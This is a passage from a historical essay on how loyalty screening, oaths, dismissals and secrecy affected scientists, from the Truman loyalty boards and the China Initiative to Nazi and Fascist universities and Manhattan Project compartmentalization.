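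Qian went on to lead China's missile programme, and in 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union had supplied missiles and engineers in the late 1950s, and China would surely have built rockets without Qian, though probably later. He might also have gone home eventually for family or patriotic reasons. But his application for citizenship suggests that, before he lost his clearance, he meant to stay.

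Qian's case gives officials a reason to consider what a rival state might gain if they deny a foreign-born scientist clearance and she leaves, as well as what she might give it if she stays. A government can cut off an excluded expert's access to new secrets, but she keeps her skill, which may be more useful to a rival than a few documents.

### What screening caught

The fear behind these measures had a real basis. In 1943, US Army codebreakers began trying to decode intercepted Soviet intelligence cables, a project later known as Venona. Soviet clerks had reused code pages meant to be used only once, which eventually let the codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. The messages pointed to several hundred people in the United States who had secretly helped Soviet intelligence, including some inside the atomic bomb project.

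Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had joined the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who started work there at 18, independently offered them information on the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of components through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Together they probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

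All three had passed wartime security checks, and later loyalty checks did not expose them either. A federal employee told Jahoda and Cook's interviewers that, with loyalty checks in general, "the real spy is never caught by this method." Codebreaking led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession helped the FBI find his courier, who led it to Greenglass. Venona also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing, and the government never prosecuted him because a trial might have revealed that it could read Soviet cables.

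A defender of screening could reply that wartime checks were hurried and that officials overlooked warnings. Fuchs had been a Communist Party member in Germany. British security officers had reports of this but cleared him anyway because the bomb project needed physicists. Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League. A strict political test would probably have stopped both men, though perhaps not Hall, who was too young to have much of a political record.

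That is the best historical argument for screening scientists, but the same test would have excluded Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and former girlfriend had all been Communist Party members. In 1943 Groves decided that he needed him more than he feared the risk.

The loyalty boards found no spies after 1947, but this is only limited evidence that the programme was ineffective. Soviet intelligence had shut down much of its American network after two defections in 1945, so there may have been few agents left to find. The boards may also have deterred new recruits. Still, the programme examined 4 million people and removed 378, and since none of those removed was a spy, the removals don't prove that it worked.

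### How the people who stayed behaved

In late 1951 Jahoda and Cook studied how the loyalty programme affected people who still had jobs. They arranged interviews with 70 professional federal employees in Washington and 15 university teachers. Many of the interviews lasted hours. The interviewers began with an imaginary case in which a loyal colleague learns that a friendly neighbour has been accused of being a communist. They asked whether he should take a job outside government, go to the security officers, or wait.

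Some people said they would stay and fight, while others would advise the colleague to leave before anyone made a charge. They revealed more when they described their daily lives. One man burned his old copies of *New Masses*, a communist magazine, when he moved house. Another began taking an earlier bus because regular passengers on his usual bus talked about politics. A third remembered office debates, a year or two before, about whether to admit communist China to the United Nations, and said he would not believe his ears if a colleague argued for it now.

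These people changed buses and burned magazines without being ordered to, because they knew that an investigation could be a punishment in itself. An elderly woman had waited more than a year for a loyalty board to clear her and had become violently ill in the meantime. Some described colleagues who were still distrusted after boards had cleared them, or who faced the same charge again when they changed departments. Because no one knew exactly what would attract suspicion, it was safest to avoid anything unusual.

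Critics of the programme unintentionally made this worse by repeating outrageous stories about people who got into trouble for reading Marx, which spread the belief that federal employees could not read him. Trust in superiors helped. One man said he would advise a colleague in his own department to fight, because the department head would support them, but would tell an innocent person anywhere else to run.

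The dismissal figures do not count rejected applicants. In the interviews, one senior employee said that officials in his department rejected applicants if there was the "vaguest doubt" that they were conservatives, and told them that someone else had got the job. He was sure the department was losing first-rate people. If other departments did the same, the 378 formal removals greatly understate how many people the programme kept out.

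Jahoda and Cook acknowledged that they could show what kinds of caution existed but not how common they were, because they had chosen people who were willing to talk at length rather than a representative sample. They also acknowledged having no interviews from before 1947 for comparison. Most of their subjects thought that some security measures were necessary, so they were not a group of rebels.

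In the spring of 1955, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld directed a much larger survey, which he and Wagner Thielens published in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*. The survey's 155 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges, according to *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede, 2022). The interviewers asked, for example, whether a professor had worried that a student might pass on a warped version of his views, and whether he had toned down anything he had written. About half the sample showed neither worry nor caution. A third were worried but had not changed their behaviour, and a sixth were worried and had taken precautions.

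No earlier survey exists to show what those numbers would have been without the loyalty tests, so it is unclear whether they are high. Two prominent reviewers drew opposite conclusions from the results about whether professors were intimidated. New Geography's *The Scared Professors* reports that 9% of professors in the 1950s study said they had toned down their writing for fear of controversy, compared with 35% in a free-speech group's survey some six decades later. Professors in recent decades have not faced McCarthy's hearings, so other pressures may silence academics just as well, or people may now admit to caution more readily. The surveys' wording and samples may also differ. In any case, loyalty tests can't account for all of the sixth who took precautions.

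Comparisons within the survey are more informative. Professors who were more tolerant of radicals were also more apprehensive, as one would expect if the pressure fell mainly on people with unpopular views. Apprehension also rose with the quality of the college, but fell at the very best ones. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer, whom Harvard had kept on when the government threatened his own clearance, suggested that administrators at those colleges protected their staff better. His explanation fits what Washington employees said about good superiors, but Lazarsfeld and Thielens never measured administrators' conduct directly. They also chose social scientists because they expected that group to feel the most pressure, so the survey provides little evidence about physicists or engineers.

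### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of technology for China. Its targets included university researchers, whether or not they did classified work. Prosecutors usually accused the researchers they charged of hiding their Chinese jobs or funding from the US agencies that paid for their research, rather than of stealing secrets.

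The US Justice Department charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many of the cases collapsed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first to go to trial. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and he was later acquitted of all charges. In January 2021 the FBI arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within days, nearly 200 people signed a colleague's letter supporting him, and MIT paid for his defence, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

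Prosecutors did win some cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. Concealing foreign pay from a funding agency is a real offence, and the agency has good reasons to want to know about it, but it is different from handing over secrets. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, saw little if any evidence that researchers had transferred trade secrets. Thorp edited *Science* and wrote as an advocate, though the court record largely supports him. The Justice Department closed the initiative in February 2022 and replaced it with a broader strategy against hostile states.

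The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran a separate and larger inquiry. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities asking them to look into undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases covered 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and that 90% involved China. Some of these scientists lost their funding or jobs.

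In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the addresses on published papers to identify Chinese-origin scientists who had moved abroad, and surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Of the researchers surveyed, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications.

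The survey probably overstates the fear. Its sample was not random, and the team warned in a preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), that the results might be biased upwards, as they would be if worried scientists were more likely to respond. Like Lazarsfeld, the team had no earlier survey to compare with. The migration figures don't depend on who answers a questionnaire, but departures were already rising before 2018 and China was offering returning scientists good jobs, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

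Jia and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They followed 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with other foreign colleagues. If the investigations did harm, the first group should have fallen behind the second after 2018. The calculation subtracts one change from another:

effect = (change in the group with Chinese collaborators) − (change in the comparison group)

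The subtraction matters because citations fell in both groups, as newer papers had had less time to attract them. On a logarithmic scale, total citations fell by 0.96 in the group with Chinese collaborators and 0.87 in the other group. The difference of −0.09 means that the first group did about 9% worse. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues estimated a loss of about 10% in citations to biomedical papers, but only 2% in the number of papers.

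The scientists published almost as much as before, but other researchers cited their work less. The work may have been worse, or colleagues may have become reluctant to cite people with links to China, and the data can't separate the two explanations. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they had dropped Chinese partners and moved to new topics. Two feared that their best work was behind them.

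The harm also spread well beyond the people under investigation. Universities with publicly known cases did no worse than the others. As in Washington in 1951, people changed what they did without being investigated themselves. Scientists of Chinese heritage described the strongest fears, although the overall loss in citations was about the same for Asian and non-Asian researchers with Chinese collaborators.

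The decline began in 2019, before Covid-19, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators. This suggests a political cause rather than the pandemic, the most obvious alternative, but the evidence is not conclusive because China's long border closures would also have hurt the fields with the most Chinese collaborators. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the NIH inquiry from those of the China Initiative, visa restrictions and the trade war, which affected the same people at about the same time. The 10% is therefore best read as an estimate of the combined effect of the climate of suspicion on these scientists in the first three years.

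Neither team tried to measure what the investigations prevented. Some researchers may have disclosed foreign contracts they would otherwise have hidden, or turned down offers from Chinese recruiters, and none of that would appear in a count of papers or citations.

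## Universities under dictatorship: dismissal, oaths and accommodation

Truman's loyalty boards removed a few hundred people in about five years. The Nazi government removed some 1,100 academics in two years, under a law that barred appeals to the courts. Fascist Italy at first dismissed far fewer, because nearly every professor took the loyalty oath the regime required. Both regimes also received voluntary help from academics.

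### The German dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after taking power, Hitler's government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most university professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university staff who were not. The law forced officials "not of Aryan descent" to retire, and a decree defined this group to include anyone with one Jewish parent or grandparent, baptized or not. It also allowed the government to dismiss people whose past politics cast doubt on their support for the national state. At first the law exempted those who had held their posts since August 1914, front-line veterans, and anyone who had lost a father or son in the war. The citizenship laws of 1935 ended that exemption.

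By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, or about 15%, according to an early count that Waldinger (2010) cites in *Quality Matters*. In mathematics the government dismissed 41 of 224 professors. Those dismissed were younger on average than those who stayed, and their papers received 47% of the citations to work that all 224 had published in leading journals since 1925. Göttingen, a leading centre of mathematics, lost 10 of its 17 professors. When Bernhard Rust, the education minister, asked David Hilbert at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics at Göttingen was doing now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was really none any more.

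Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated quickly, and the largest group eventually settled in the United States. Most of the few who stayed in Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Some of the scientists who emigrated went on to work against Germany. The physicist Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos ten years later.

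Few colleagues of the dismissed scholars objected in public. The physicist James Franck, a veteran whom the law exempted, resigned from Göttingen in April 1933 and made his reasons public. In response, 42 Göttingen lecturers signed a statement accusing him of helping foreign propaganda. Max Planck raised the case of the chemist Fritz Haber with Hitler in person, without success. Otto Krayer, a young pharmacologist who was not Jewish, turned down a chair because the government had taken it from a Jewish colleague. The education ministry banned him from the universities, and he emigrated.

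The vacancies created by the dismissals also gave younger academics a reason to keep quiet. In mathematics, though, many of these posts stayed empty for years. The German states had put the dismissed chair-holders into early retirement and did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary, and there were too few suitable candidates.

### What the dismissals cost

In a series of studies, Waldinger used the dismissals to estimate how much leading scientists contribute to their departments. This is normally hard to measure, because good departments also attract good students and money. But the government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, so some departments suddenly lost their leading scientists while others lost nobody, and Waldinger compared the two groups.

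The first study covers 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger gave each professor a score, the yearly average of citations to papers published from 1925 to 1932. A professor with two papers in those eight years, one cited 10 times and the other 6, scores (10 + 6) ÷ 8 = 2. A department's score is the average for its professors, so it dropped after 1933 if the dismissed professors had higher scores than those who stayed. Waldinger checked whether students did worse in departments whose scores had dropped, allowing for lasting differences between departments and for anything that affected everyone who graduated in the same year.

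When a department's score fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely departments differed), a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by about 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. The chance of becoming a full professor fell by 10 points, compared with an average of 19%, and lifetime citations fell by about 6, compared with an average of 11. Very few of the students were Jewish, and leaving out those who were did not change the results, so the purge also damaged the careers of people the government had no wish to exclude.

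To find out whether the dismissals also harmed the professors who stayed, Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who lost many colleagues in their own department did no worse afterwards than those who lost none, even when Waldinger counted only colleagues in the same specialty. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reports that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of the people around them.

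In the 2009 version, losing a co-author did reduce an average scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, if the two had written together in the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at different universities. That fits Polanyi's picture of scientists who coordinate through each other's results, since the work a physicist most needed to see was often done in another city.

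The finding about local colleagues does not mean that the purge was harmless. Waldinger compared departments with one another, so he would have missed any damage that the regime did to all of them equally. The departments also lost everything that the dismissed scientists would have produced.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of dismissing scientists with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run, and losing star scientists did the most harm. The scientists who stayed seem to have worked about as well as before, but their departments could not find equally good replacements for those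 dismissed.

Much research now needs far more expensive equipment than research did in the 1930s. An AI lab without computing power would fall behind quickly however good its staff, so Waldinger's four-to-one ratio should not be applied directly to modern laboratories.

### The Italian oath of 1931

Mussolini's government took longer to gain control of the universities. From December 1925 it could dismiss any state employee whose conduct was "incompatible" with its policies, but it used this power on only a few professors and often preferred an administrative excuse, according to Signori's *La svolta del 1931 negli atenei italiani* (2021). This was partly because it had too few able Fascists to replace them. Carlo Scorza, who ran the Fascist student organization, admitted to Mussolini in 1931 that antifascist professors were almost never the worst ones, and that some hasty replacements had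 reflected poorly on Fascism.

An oath let Italy's Fascist regime keep the professors and still claim their support. Since 1924, professors had sworn loyalty to the king, the constitution and the country. A decree of August 1931 added loyalty to the Fascist regime and a promise to raise citizens devoted to it, as Pomante (2021) describes in *«Sarebbe una menzogna giurare quello in cui non si crede»*. Anyone who refused to swear the new oath would lose his post.

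The education minister soon announced that only 12 of some 1,200 professors had refused. They included Vito Volterra, one of Italy's most eminent mathematicians. The true number was higher, because others avoided the oath without openly refusing it. Some retired early. The lawyer Mario Rotondi moved to the Catholic University of Milan, a private institution where the oath was not compulsory, and the economist Piero Sraffa stayed at Cambridge. Signori counts 23 cases in all, which still means that about 98% of professors complied. Scarantino argues in *Gli undici erano decine* that a dozen refusals suited the government very well, because they made the signatures look voluntary and were few enough to mock.

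### Why almost everyone signed

Few of the professors who signed the oath did so out of enthusiasm. In 1928 a Fascist journalist complained that only 2% of professors were Fascists. *L'Ateneo durante il regime fascista* (Guarnieri, 2024) reports that more academics from Florence than from Rome or Turin signed the philosopher Benedetto Croce's antifascist manifesto in 1925, yet no professor at Florence refused the oath six years later.

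Money was part of the reason. Scarantino points out that nearly all the known refusers were close to retirement and kept their pensions, whereas a younger man could lose his whole income. The historian Gaetano De Sanctis, who refused, remembered a colleague visiting him in tears. The man said he would be covering his life's work with shame, but he could not put his young children out on the street.

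Others signed on the advice of people they respected. Pope Pius XI suggested that Catholics could swear with a private reservation for their conscience. Croce told professors to stay in the universities and teach the values of freedom. The underground Communist Party told its members to sign so that it would keep a foothold there.

Giuseppe Levi, an outspoken antifascist who taught anatomy at Turin, had several of these reasons for signing. Goodstein (2018), in *To Sign or Not to Sign*, reconstructs his decision from his letters to the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita. Levi called the oath "an intolerable humiliation" and told his rector that biology had nothing to do with producing good Fascists. But he feared for his family's finances, the government was ready to take away his passport, and he did not want to abandon his students. He signed after the minister assured him that he could think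 as he liked. One of his students recalled that the class applauded when he explained why he had signed.

Levi told Levi-Civita that the law would have failed if 50 other professors had protested as the two of them had. De Sanctis thought it would have taken several hundred. No professor could know whether enough others would join him, and one who refused alone would lose his job without changing anything. Giorgio Levi Della Vida, another of the twelve, said that they had each decided separately.

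Levi's later career is the best evidence for Croce's advice. In the 1930s he trained three future Nobel laureates in his laboratory, Salvador Luria, Rita Levi-Montalcini and Renato Dulbecco. If he had refused the oath, they might have had a much worse teacher.

The 1931 oath made the next restrictions easier to impose. From December 1932 only Fascist Party members could qualify as university lecturers or compete for professorships, and in 1933 the government extended the oath to lecturers without a permanent post. Scarantino argues that these rules did more damage than the original oath because they drove out young researchers before they had established careers. Luigi Gorini, a young assistant at Pavia, gave up his post rather than take the oath and eventually became a professor at Harvard. He recalled about a hundred refusals among university people of all ranks. Historians have trouble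 checking his figure because lecturers who never applied for a post seldom appear in university records.

Signing the oath protected Levi and Levi-Civita for only seven years. Both were Jewish and lost their posts under the racial laws of 1938, along with about 250 other scientists.

### "German physics" and the scientists who volunteered

A few German scientists wanted the state to control the content of physics as well as who worked in it. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, led the "German physics" movement, which rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish inventions. In 1937 the newspaper of the SS, the Nazi security organization, called Werner Heisenberg a "white Jew" for teaching these theories. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who cleared him a year later. Heisenberg still did not get the chair he had hoped for in Munich,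 which went to an opponent of modern physics.

Waldinger reports a consensus among historians that the movement never had much influence on other physicists. At a meeting in Munich in 1940, its supporters had to concede that relativity and quantum mechanics were established parts of physics. Leading researchers then warned the government that Germany was falling behind the United States in a science it needed for the war. Officials had little reason to give up useful physics to please Stark, but they expected physicists to keep quiet about its origins. Himmler advised Heisenberg to separate scientific results from the people who had found them.

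But a regime's need for results does not always protect the science. The Soviet Union badly needed better harvests, yet Stalin let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics. Physicists in Germany had an advantage because weapons based on wrong theories would soon visibly fail.

After the war, many German physicists presented their victory over Stark as resistance to Nazism. The historian Mark Walker disagrees. He and other historians found that many scientists offered the regime their services unasked, a practice some historians call *self-mobilization*. In April 1939, for example, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote unprompted to the army that nuclear physics might make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Harteck later said he had wanted research money and that the army had it.

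German scientists had reasons to do war work even if they were not Nazis. It brought money and could keep a young assistant out of the fighting, and some scientists were patriots who disliked Hitler but wanted Germany to win. Agronomists and geographers volunteered for plainly criminal projects, drawing up plans to settle Germans in conquered eastern Europe by expelling the people who lived there or letting them starve.

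### Why communist control succeeded in some countries and not others

After 1945, communist governments in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland copied the Soviet university system. They took control of appointments, made Marxism-Leninism a compulsory subject and tried to recruit students mainly from workers' families. John Connelly's *Captive University* (2000) compares the three countries and finds that the same policy produced very different universities.

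The East German party got most of what it wanted from the universities. The Soviet occupiers had already removed most of the professors in their zone for Nazi ties, and those who remained had little moral authority to resist. The party also recruited large numbers of working-class students, who often felt they owed it their education. Until 1961 opponents could leave through Berlin, which made the universities easier to control but deprived them of many talented people.

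Polish professors resisted communist control best. The German occupiers had closed Poland's universities and murdered many of its scholars, and the survivors had risked their lives to teach in secret. They came out of the war with great prestige and strong loyalty to one another. The communists could not easily do without them because so few scholars were left, and some party officials respected their old teachers. Many older professors stayed in charge of training their successors, so students from working-class families often picked up the profession's values rather than the party's.

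The Czech universities had also been closed during the war, but their professors emerged less united than Poland's. The Communist Party was popular there, and after it seized power in February 1948, its student activists led purges of staff and students. The party broke the power of the old professors more thoroughly than the Polish party did, but was less successful than the East German party at recruiting workers' children as students.

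Connelly compared only three countries, and they differed in many other ways, including the strength of the Church and the number of Soviet troops. Still, his explanation fits Italy, where professors faced the oath one by one. A government finds it much harder to replace people who support one another, particularly when it has no one else to do their jobs.

### What applies in a democracy

Merton was right that dictatorship would violate the norms of science, but it violated some more than others. The Nazi regime abandoned universalism in deciding who could work as a scientist, but largely kept it in judging which physics was true, because it needed the results. Organized skepticism was weakest on questions that mattered to Nazi ideology, such as race, where many scientists supplied the regime with arguments. Germany still built the first long-range ballistic missile. A dictatorship can get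 impressive technology from scientists who have lost much of their autonomy, at least for some years and in fields it is willing to fund.

A democracy is very unlikely to repeat the worst of this. No American loyalty programme removed close to 15% of the country's researchers. The California professors who refused their oath won their case in court, an option German professors did not have. Newspapers could report on the California dispute, and several of the professors who lost their jobs found new ones. In Germany and Italy the state ran nearly all the universities, so a scholar who lost a post could seldom find another without emigrating.

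The last of these protections is weaker in a field with few employers. If a government required clearances at every frontier lab, a researcher who failed to get one could not move to a competitor. Her position would be closer to that of an Italian professor than to that of a Berkeley physicist in 1950, although she could pursue other careers and would not need to fear the police.

The harm Waldinger measured can also occur in a democracy. A student who loses an excellent supervisor is worse off whether the supervisor left because of a racial law or a refused clearance. How much a democracy loses this way depends on how many people it excludes, how good they are and how easily their employers can replace them.

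Levi's problem would also remain, because researchers who object to a new rule have mortgages and visas to think about and would each prefer not to object alone. In a democracy they can at least find out what their colleagues think, organize openly and publish a joint letter. Self-mobilization may well be more common in a free country than it was in Germany, because more scientists in a free country sincerely support the government's aims.

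## Secrecy: what it does to research inside and outside the secret programme

Secrecy rules affect researchers who have passed every loyalty test, as well as people outside the programme. Suppose a chemist makes a small error in measuring a property of uranium. If she publishes the number, someone in another country may repeat the measurement and find the mistake. But if a rule limits her report to 12 cleared readers, the mistake will remain unless one of them has the skill and time to check her work. Outsiders cannot build on her result, and those who need the number must measure it themselves.

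### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

General Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, wrote in his memoirs that compartmentalization, the need-to-know rule, was "the very heart of security." The rule meant a spy could betray only one part of the project. Groves also thought it made people more efficient, because it kept them from spending time on other people's problems.

The rule was strictest at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, from the common uranium-238. Bill Wilcox, a young chemist there, had to call uranium by the codename "Tuballoy" or risk prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*.

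The physicist Edward Condon came to Los Alamos in the spring of 1943 as Oppenheimer's deputy and resigned after about six weeks. Groves had rebuked Oppenheimer for discussing plutonium supplies with the head of the Chicago laboratory working on them. Condon wrote to Oppenheimer that the secrecy policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." He also found the talk of censoring mail and telephone calls depressing.

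But inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer got much of what Condon wanted. He held a weekly colloquium where scientists from every division could hear about the main problems of the bomb. Groves disliked this but tolerated it, and in exchange the scientists accepted a fence, isolation and censored letters. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman remembers how freely people argued there. Feynman was in his mid-twenties, but Hans Bethe, who headed his division, came to his office to have ideas attacked. Niels Bohr sought Feynman out because nobody else in the room would tell Bohr that an idea was crazy. Merton's organized skepticism could evidently survive secrecy towards outsiders, provided that the people inside could talk to one another.

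Free discussion also made the laboratory easier to spy on, since Klaus Fuchs heard much more there than he would have under Groves's rule. Oppenheimer in effect accepted a greater risk of leaks in return for faster work.

Secrecy between programmes did more damage. President Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and the Navy's Philip Abelson went on separating uranium by his own method. Groves's advisers knew of it but dismissed it as too slow to produce bomb material. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer realised that Oak Ridge could use Abelson's slightly enriched uranium as a better starting material. Groves had a plant built within months, and later agreed that overlooking this use had been a serious blunder. Secrecy was only part of the cause, since his advisers had also treated the methods as rivals, but regular contact between the Navy group and the bomb project would probably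 have exposed the mistake sooner.

Feynman describes another case, at Los Alamos itself, where the Army had sent clever young technicians to run calculations on IBM punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they completed nine in three months. They also began working at night without supervision and invented better procedures.

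That is a ninefold increase, from one problem every three months to three every month. Other things changed besides the explanation. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the group, and the technicians learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. But some of them had worked out improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without understanding the numbers they were punching.

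### Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge

Los Alamos needed to know how much uranium-235 the Oak Ridge samples contained. It sent instructions for measuring this, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting it wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them did not even know they were separating uranium.

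Segrè eventually got permission. In the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution in water, and he asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. Nobody there had considered this, and the Army concluded from their alarm that outsiders should have told them nothing.

The danger came from the water. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and each may split another nucleus. Whether the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor:

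k = (neutrons released per fission) × (share of them that cause another fission)

With 2.5 neutrons per fission, the reaction dies out if 30% of the neutrons cause another fission (k = 0.75) and grows if 45% do (k ≈ 1.13). Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. A bare sphere of the metal therefore needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a reaction, while less than 1 kilogram can be enough in water.

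Army officials had concluded that the plant was safe because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and knew that the plant would never hold that much purified material in one place. They did not know about the effect of water. The physicists at Los Alamos did, but they did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the engineers at Oak Ridge did not know that their storage could be dangerous. Nobody had all the facts needed to see the danger, and Segrè discovered it only because he was visiting the plant for another reason.

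Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christie's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman went to deliver the results because Christie had caught pneumonia, and he found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large stacks of boxes in one room but missed another stack on the other side of the wall, close enough for neutrons to pass between them.

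The staff could apply two simple remedies, adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes further apart. But the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the engineers these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman thought that people could not reliably follow rules they did not understand. He replied as Oppenheimer had told him to if he met resistance, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the process worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

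Feynman then explained neutrons to the engineers, who set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant for the purified material. A few months later he returned to inspect the blueprints, which he could barely read. He pointed at a symbol he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real flaw. He was lucky to have picked that symbol, but they could see the flaw for themselves only because they now knew what to look for.

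Feynman told the story many years later and clearly enjoyed telling it, so he may have embellished the dialogue. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, and Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster* places the visit at the Y-12 plant in 1944. He probably exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up. A solution that starts a chain reaction usually gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby but does not destroy the building. This happened at Y-12 in 1958, when enriched uranium solution collected in a drum and the reaction irradiated eight men, all of whom survived. The staff had known the physics for years by then, so explaining a danger does not always prevent an accident.

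### Classified journals, conferences and review

After the war, American weapons laboratories became permanent, and their scientists needed some way to check and share secret work. The historian Peter Westwick describes in *Secret Science* (2000) how the national laboratories built a smaller, classified version of the scientific community. They held classified conferences, circulated classified journals and reports, and had cleared colleagues review one another's work. Secrecy still denied these scientists much of their audience, but a physicist at one laboratory could learn what another had found, which Groves's rule would often have prevented.

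The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the Livermore laboratory in California in the 1980s and found that this substitute was weaker than open science. Weapons designers wrote comparatively little and passed on much of their knowledge by word of mouth. Their reports often did not go through the anonymous refereeing that journals require. A designer could be famous within the laboratory but unknown outside it, with few publications to show another employer. This made leaving harder and so reduced designers' autonomy.

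Livermore's designers had other checks on their work. Colleagues questioned a proposed weapon closely before a test, and the underground explosion then showed whether the designers' prediction was right. Such tests could catch errors that a referee would miss, but few fields of research have a test as decisive.

The dispute over Livermore's X-ray laser in the 1980s shows how classified review can both succeed and fail. The laser was supposed to use a nuclear explosion to power beams that would destroy missiles. In 1983 the physicist Edward Teller told President Reagan's science adviser that it was ready for engineering work. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, considered this badly misleading, but the laboratory's director would not let him send a correction. Woodruff resigned in 1985. Meanwhile, physicists at Los Alamos had found that Livermore's instruments made the laser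 look brighter than it was.

A rival laboratory with cleared experts had found the error, much as an outside group might have done in open science. But Woodruff could not legally take his objections to the press or an open journal, and his own director controlled the official route. The public did not hear of the dispute until 1987. Cleared reviewers can protect a programme from its mistakes only if their criticism reaches the people making the decisions.

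### Wartime inventions that nobody could read

Secrecy also affects people who have never worked on a secret project. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep secret any invention whose disclosure might harm national defence. The office then stopped examining the application, and an inventor who disclosed the invention could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for two years. Inventors could not appeal. By 1945 the office had issued about 11,200 such orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, in fields including radar and synthetic rubber.

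Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archival lists to identify 8,475 of these applications, 6,353 of which became patents. He left out the atomic bomb patents because most of them stayed secret after the war. A simple comparison of secret patents with others would be misleading because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents later received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

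Gross instead used the fact that the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, on 30 November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 was secret for only a few months. He compared secret patents with public ones from the same field and year, and checked whether the gap between them changed as secrecy got shorter. If standards for imposing secrecy stayed about the same through the war, as the records suggest, any change in the gap should come from the length of secrecy.

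Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related, not that its inventor had read the earlier patent. The gap appeared mainly in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work. Because the gap faded, the finding suggests that secrecy delayed these lines of research without ending them.

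Government contractors showed no such loss. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so their work may have kept reaching the people most likely to develop it. Contractors differed from other firms in many ways, but the result is consistent with Los Alamos, where scientists worked well in secret when they could talk to the right colleagues.

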